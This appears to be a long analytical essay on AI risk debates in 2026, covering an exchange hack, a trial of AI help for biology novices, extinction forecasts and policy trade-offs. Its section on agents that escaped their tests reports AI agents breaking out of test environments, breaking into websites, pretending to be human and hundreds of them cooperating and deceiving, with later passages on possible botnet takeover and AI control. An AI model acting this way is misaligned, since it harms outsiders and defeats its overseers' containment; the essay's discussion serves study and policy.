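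Others put more emphasis on the attackers' AI. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that AI was helping hackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make such attacks much more powerful soon. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, suggests the false recruiters may have used AI to make the personal photos and videos that won the engineer's trust, but says this is unclear. They may be right about later attacks, but the known facts of this one fit Segal's account better.

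Segal's main remedy is for engineers to run unfamiliar code on a cheap, disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code away from everything else. Segal also wants companies to promise not to punish employees who report a suspicious job interview, because reporting the attack means admitting that they looked for another job.

Binance replaced 98% of the missing tokens within two days of the theft, and by early November about $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen or blocked. The company promised to bear the loss itself, but a smaller exchange without its reserves might have had to pass the loss on to its customers.

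The theft also shows that a list of weaknesses achieves little if nobody acts on it. Binance noticed the June intrusion, replaced the device and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. Two of the other weaknesses, a work computer that ran a stranger's code and a pass with too much authority, were of kinds that security staff had known about for years.

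### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how someone builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models without the usual safety filters.

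| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with AI got further on average, and more people in it completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

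Later evidence suggests that AI helps much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with work at a laboratory bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The paper also describes AI agents that outperformed the typical expert on several digital tasks. In one set of experiments, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by a model.

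The first of those findings weakens the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay that biological terrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk because the information is already online. The comparison group also had internet access but did far worse. Chan and colleagues still consider physical skill a substantial barrier, though they cite an analysis that disputes this and argues that the newest models can accurately guide a user through the laboratory work.

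No trial as large as Hong and colleagues' has tested the models of late 2026 in a real laboratory. The AI developer Reflection compared how well its new Beam model and Kimi K3 help novices plan such work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. This conclusion is too confident, because the trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

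How much AI helps depends on who uses it. Chan and colleagues expect a lone attacker to gain information but still lack practical skill. An organised group can combine the information with skills and equipment it already has, and an insider can avoid many of the checks. States may gain relatively less because they start with more, but even a small improvement could matter to a large weapons programme. A trial of novices provides little evidence about any of these users except the lone attacker.

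Attackers who can't make their own DNA must get it elsewhere, so the companies that make it to order are well placed to stop them. Kapoor and Narayanan want these companies to screen orders better. But many screening systems check for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can help to design sequences that look different but do the same thing. Screening will therefore need regular improvement as the models advance.

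### Agents that escaped their tests

In 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments in at least three major incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes agents that broke into websites and pretended to be human. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person and hides more important questions. On this view, the incidents were failures to contain programs optimizing for test scores.

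Cotra, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, found it far more severe than she had expected. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had worked together. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, and that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company. Nobody can measure that distance, so the figure is best read as a statement of alarm, and is less informative than her evidence of cooperation and deception.

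Under either reading, AI companies need stronger barriers around their tests and less access for each agent. The task is harder if Cotra is right, because agents that search for a way out behave like attackers who choose the weakest point. The incidents also challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations would discover dangerous behaviour in low-stakes settings before giving a system real power. The companies and government testers did discover it, but only after the agents had harmed outsiders. Other organisations can learn from such failures only if they hear about them, and Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known about one incident for many months before it became public.

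### Harms that defences may not stop

Humanity could not recover from extinction the way Binance could refill its wallets after the theft. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that resilience includes preventing harm as well as repairing it. But defenders would have to do all the useful work before an irreversible disaster, which requires knowing roughly what to prepare for. That is difficult if, as they themselves believe, AI's risks are hard to identify beforehand.

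Defence can also cost more than attack. If a country has n systems and each has a probability q of keeping a serious flaw, then, assuming the flaws are independent:

chance that at least one system is open = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1,000 systems each independently have a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 63%. Software defenders can partly offset this risk because a company can write one fix and send it to every customer almost for free. A defence against a new disease might require laboratories, factories and years of trials, so experience with computer security is a poor guide to whether defenders will win in biology.

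A list of known weaknesses will also be incomplete. Experts studied HAWK for two years before anyone found the flaw, and the designers of a new system can't list problems that depend on mathematics nobody has discovered. General measures such as backups, incident reports and spare hospital beds help against some unforeseen threats. Researchers can also look for weaknesses before anyone can exploit them. Biologists did this with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Several scientists publicly gave up work towards creating them. This was a precaution, so resilience alone may not be enough even when people see a danger early.

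### Danger without rogue AI

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people worry too much about whether a superintelligent system would escape control. He thinks the greater danger is the power that such a system would give to anyone who had it, including people it obeyed. His argument has four steps:

1. A deep understanding of the world can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern electronics and medicine, and also nuclear weapons.
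2. Superintelligent AI would make discoveries much faster and would reduce the skill and money needed to use them.
3. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but armies, careless companies or criminals can build or alter models that don't refuse.
4. A few people would want to use the most destructive discoveries. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons.

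Nielsen calls a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin". Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such technologies exist. Nobody knows of one yet, and Nielsen's argument doesn't show that one exists. But the argument undermines the common reasoning that AI can't threaten humanity because it will never turn against its users. It also means that even perfect alignment would solve only part of the problem. Nielsen thinks work on alignment may increase the danger by making AI products more attractive, which speeds up their development.

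He thinks the best reply is that people will deal with problems as they arise, as they usually have with new technology. Governments could use AI to help control laboratory equipment and screen DNA orders. He expects this to work well for a while, then fail if capabilities improve faster than institutions can adapt. He also sees no rule that a weapon must have an equally cheap defence.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Nielsen wants people to strengthen governance and defences across society instead of concentrating more power in AI companies. But Narayanan and Kapoor favour cautious open release of the most capable models because defenders need good tools, while Nielsen fears that open release would put a recipe for ruin within reach of more people. In his argument, Nielsen assumes superintelligence and sets aside when it would arrive. If it is many decades away, defenders have time to learn from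 weaker models, but if it could arrive by 2030, open release is riskier because nobody can take a model back after people have downloaded it.

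## How much weight a disputed forecast should carry

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and posted a warning on X. He was 27 and had spent about three years in AI research, most of it at OpenAI. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that the post passed 150 million views.

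Senior researchers backed the warning of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). Christiano, a former head of safety at a US government AI centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop.

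Coxon was describing what other people believe, while Hubinger gave a personal estimate. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, such as an engineered virus, an estimate like Hubinger's combines two judgements:

chance of extinction by 2036 = chance that superintelligence arrives by then × chance that it kills everyone by then if it does

Suppose two people both put the chance that superintelligence would cause extinction, if it arrives, at 25%. If one gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving and the other gives it 20%, their estimates of the risk of extinction are 15% and 5%. Doubt about the date cuts the risk to a third, but 5% would still be extraordinary. A critic who thinks the risk is negligible therefore has to argue that the 25% is also too high, or give superintelligence a far lower chance of arriving than Erdil does.

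A few days after Coxon's post, the head of Anthropic called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable, equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

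Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

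### Narayanan and Kapoor's response

Narayanan and Kapoor published a reply of more than 13,000 words on 14 September. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) notes that they did not respond directly to the 10% figure. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) focuses on why agents had escaped and what would stop others from escaping.

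They agreed with computer security specialists that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they also agreed with AI safety researchers that more capable agents will be harder to contain. They want more spending on AI control, which means limiting what a system can do even if its aims are wrong, and expect an extra dollar to achieve more there than in alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

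Narayanan and Kapoor admitted three mistakes. In 2025 they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as computer security, because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

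These concessions are serious because the first two concern the normal technology view's claim that people would stay in control. The two writers still think the incidents support their view that danger grows gradually enough for people to notice it. The agents misbehaved when they were far from able to cause serious harm, they hid their traces badly, and the public reacted fiercely. After the same attack, Amodei expected something far worse within a year. Both readings fit the incident, and they differ mainly over whether companies will improve their controls faster than the agents improve.

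In the reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also support acting on an uncertain forecast. They wrote that nobody can yet be sure whether AI will favour attackers over defenders in computer security, but that the evidence already justifies urgent action. Before acting, they want a specific danger to be identified, and they reject the assumption that any escaped agent leads to an endless list of catastrophes.

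### Where the numbers come from

Two years earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued against using figures like Hubinger's in policy. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways to justify a probability. An insurer uses a reference class, such as past accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer estimating the risk from a giant asteroid has a tested physical theory and can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts. Someone who has neither can only offer a judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

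They support this with the 2022 tournament, in which the participants spent months trying to persuade one another and few changed their minds:

| Estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quarter of estimates ends at | 0.25% | Almost zero |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Upper quarter of estimates begins at | 12% | 1% |

One person's estimates can vary too. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% for the "existential threat" on another.

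A good record might be reason to trust a forecaster who gives no explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no record could show who is right about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with the Brier score.

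Those numbers are so large because hardly any of the questions concern rare events. A test made only of rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand unrelated events, about ten should happen, and if none do, the estimates are clearly too high. It is therefore easier to detect that someone exaggerates rare dangers than the essay suggests. But a forecaster's record on a thousand questions about bank failures and earthquakes would still be little evidence of whether they understand superintelligence, so the missing reference class remains the more serious problem.

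Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could equally be because learning about the dangers makes people worry or because people who already worry choose to learn about them.

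These arguments are good reasons to ignore the difference between estimates of 5% and 12%, but much weaker reasons to act as though the risk were zero. Governments spend money to prevent nuclear war even though nobody has a reliable probability for that either. A reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is no better supported by a reference class than Hubinger's claim is.

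### A bus with a 10% chance of crashing

Huang told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in the Guardian that if people heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus". Both could be right, though Constantin describes the exchange as an argument. Huang was talking about where the number comes from, and Hinton about what people should do if it is roughly correct.

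Hinton's bus example is vivid because it gives the passenger a known chance of a crash. A bus company knows how often its buses crash, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI. A closer parallel would be a passenger who hears from several mechanics that the brakes may be faulty, with each mechanic giving a different probability. Most people would want somebody to inspect the brakes before the bus left, even without agreeing on a number.

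The passenger in Hinton's comparison also loses little by waiting for a later bus. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a long delay would mean many deaths that AI could have prevented. The comparison leaves out this harm from delay, and it leaves out that most people have no say in whether the AI companies continue developing AI.

Huang said in the same interview that AI companies should not release systems they can't control. Applying that rule doesn't require estimating the risk of extinction, but somebody has to judge whether a company has control. The rule also covers only release, and the Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI was still testing.

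*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Even a government that knew the chance of extinction was exactly 10% would need to know how much each possible law would change that chance.

### Who gains from the warnings

Some critics object more to the people making the forecasts than to the numbers. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball writes that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines. In this account, the companies present their technology as the product of such special genius that only they can understand its dangers. Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly asked why a junior researcher's opinion should carry so much authority.

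Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that Amodei, Altman and Musk warned about existential risk just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Lennard does not claim to know what the executives believe, but argues that such talk is convenient for them either way.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A company in that position may gain from rules that hold its rivals back.

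Commercial interest explains some of the warnings better than others. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, and Fortune (2026) noted that giving them up protects him from the charge that he was talking up their value. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but a statement that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence is unlikely to help sell its shares. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings.

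The researchers can be sincere and still be wrong. People who train AI models know a great deal about how models behave in tests, but much less about how armies, courts or electricity companies would respond to an attack. Ball's complaint about expertise is strongest against their predictions of those responses, and weak against evidence that anyone can examine, such as what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

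Amodei's interests are harder to separate from his argument, so his proposals need to bind Anthropic in ways that outsiders can check. Outside evaluators are a step towards that, but Anthropic decided how much of METR's assessment the public could read. Giving evaluators full access does not answer Karpf's objection if they can publish little of what they find.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

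It is easier to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms than to test anyone's motives. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

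Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

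The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
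| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six results suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they corrected for results that might look significant by chance. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant, and the fall of 0.42 was borderline. In the third experiment, every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

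This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs. However, five headlines in an experiment are far less exposure than the coverage of September 2026. Lennard's argument is also mainly about what companies and politicians choose to discuss. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the experiments do not show whether extinction talk affects funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. Researchers could examine this by comparing parliamentary hearings and regulators' budgets before and after the September warnings.

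The dispute is older than these warnings. In 2023 the journal Nature told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and *Big bang, low bar* was a response. A regulator with a fixed staff has to choose what to investigate first, but some measures help with both present and future dangers. Making companies liable for what their agents do would cover an agent that leaks medical records as well as one that attacks a power grid.

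### Two policies and two futures

The most practical sceptical argument is that drastic measures could do more harm than the danger they are meant to prevent. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government serious about keeping dangerous models out of circulation would need to license developers and restrict open-weight models. It might soon decide which AI research people could publish. People would demand the same controls for every later technology with dangerous uses, so the government's new powers could keep growing.

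The early internet provides examples of both proposed and actual restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making information online. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the encryption rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they might have prevented much of that business.

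People who favour restriction have also considered the concentration of power. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research, with the United States and China cooperating. Spreading power is a sensible answer to the objection, but each added company or country is another party that must keep the agreement.

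A small example shows what the choice depends on. Restriction here means licences and limits on the pace of development, and resilience means strengthening defences while leaving development largely free. The numbers are invented, and each gives the average harm to society, including lost benefits:

| Policy | AI stays normal | Superintelligence arrives soon |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 10 | 40 |
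| Resilience | 2 | 100 |

If AI stays normal, restriction costs 8 points more than resilience. If superintelligence arrives soon, restriction saves 60 points. Restriction is the better policy when the chance of superintelligence arriving soon is greater than:

8 ÷ (8 + 60) = about 12%

With these numbers Kokotajlo and Erdil should both choose restriction, since even Erdil's 20% is above 12%. Changing the other assumptions can matter more than changing the forecast:

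| Change to the example | Restriction is better above |
|---|---|
| Resilience works better, and harm under it falls from 100 to 60 | 29% |
| Restriction costs 30 instead of 10 if AI stays normal | 32% |
| Restriction buys only a few months, and harm under it rises from 40 to 90 | 44% |
| Restriction concentrates power dangerously, and harm under it rises from 40 to 110 | Never |

The third row is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan expect, since they think rivals would match restricted models within months. They add that a single breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could defeat a policy that relies on restriction alone. Amodei hopes for a slowdown of a year or two, but only if companies coordinate, and he would use the time for alignment work. Evidence about how long a slowdown could last would therefore help a government more than another survey about extinction.

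Suppose extinction in the example counts as a loss of a million points instead of a hundred. At almost any probability, the better choice then depends on whether restriction makes extinction even slightly less likely or slightly more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. Their warning is fair, because enormous stakes can make a weak argument look decisive. But the same stakes apply to their own claim that restriction would increase the risk, so that claim would need strong evidence too.

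Governments can also combine the two policies. Predd, Baker and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) that people need both a society in which they keep meaningful control alongside AI and security arrangements that keep competing powers stable. A government could pay for defences now and prepare limits on development that take effect only if AI agents pass an agreed test, such as attacking well-defended networks without human help. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of restriction while AI remains a normal technology. It would fail if AI became dangerous faster than the government could react, or inside a company that kept the change secret.

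### What doubt leaves to govern

Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks none of their arguments is decisive. A responsible sceptic must therefore accept that the superintelligence view may be right, and Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. An individual who thinks the view is probably wrong can reasonably go on with life, but a government still has to decide what to do about the remaining chance, as it does with floods.

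Even a forecaster who gives superintelligence by 2030 a 60% chance leaves a 40% chance that it won't arrive by then, in which case severe restrictions might have delayed medicines and strengthened governments for little benefit. Such a forecaster has good reason to prefer reversible measures, unless waiting would make it too late to act.

In their 2025 statement in Asterisk, the "AI 2027" forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. The table compares their positions, using the July 2026 plan and Narayanan and Kapoor's own essays for the last row:

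| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | "AI 2027" forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors who test models during training as well as afterwards | Support | Support |
| Stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside safety researchers | Support | Support |
| Technical experts in government who track what AI can do | Support | Support |
| No autonomous control of critical systems by current AI | Support | Support, but might allow it once developers have rigorously shown a system to be safe |
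| Controls that work even if a model is misaligned | Support as a main protection | Support, but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman |
| Slowing frontier AI | Reject restrictions on development, but want standards for how companies run themselves to set the pace | Want to delay superintelligence until 2040 |

Both sides can support the first three measures because they impose little burden if AI remains a normal technology and would give early evidence if it doesn't. Auditors inside a company could see a sudden acceleration in its research long before it showed up in products or economic statistics. Amodei's embedded evaluators are a version of this idea.

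If the "AI 2027" forecasters are right that controls will fail against superhuman systems, a government that adopted only the measures both sides support would learn about the danger without being able to stop it. Audits would also require deciding in advance what happens when an auditor finds something alarming. Even the uncontroversial measures have made little progress in Washington. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research.
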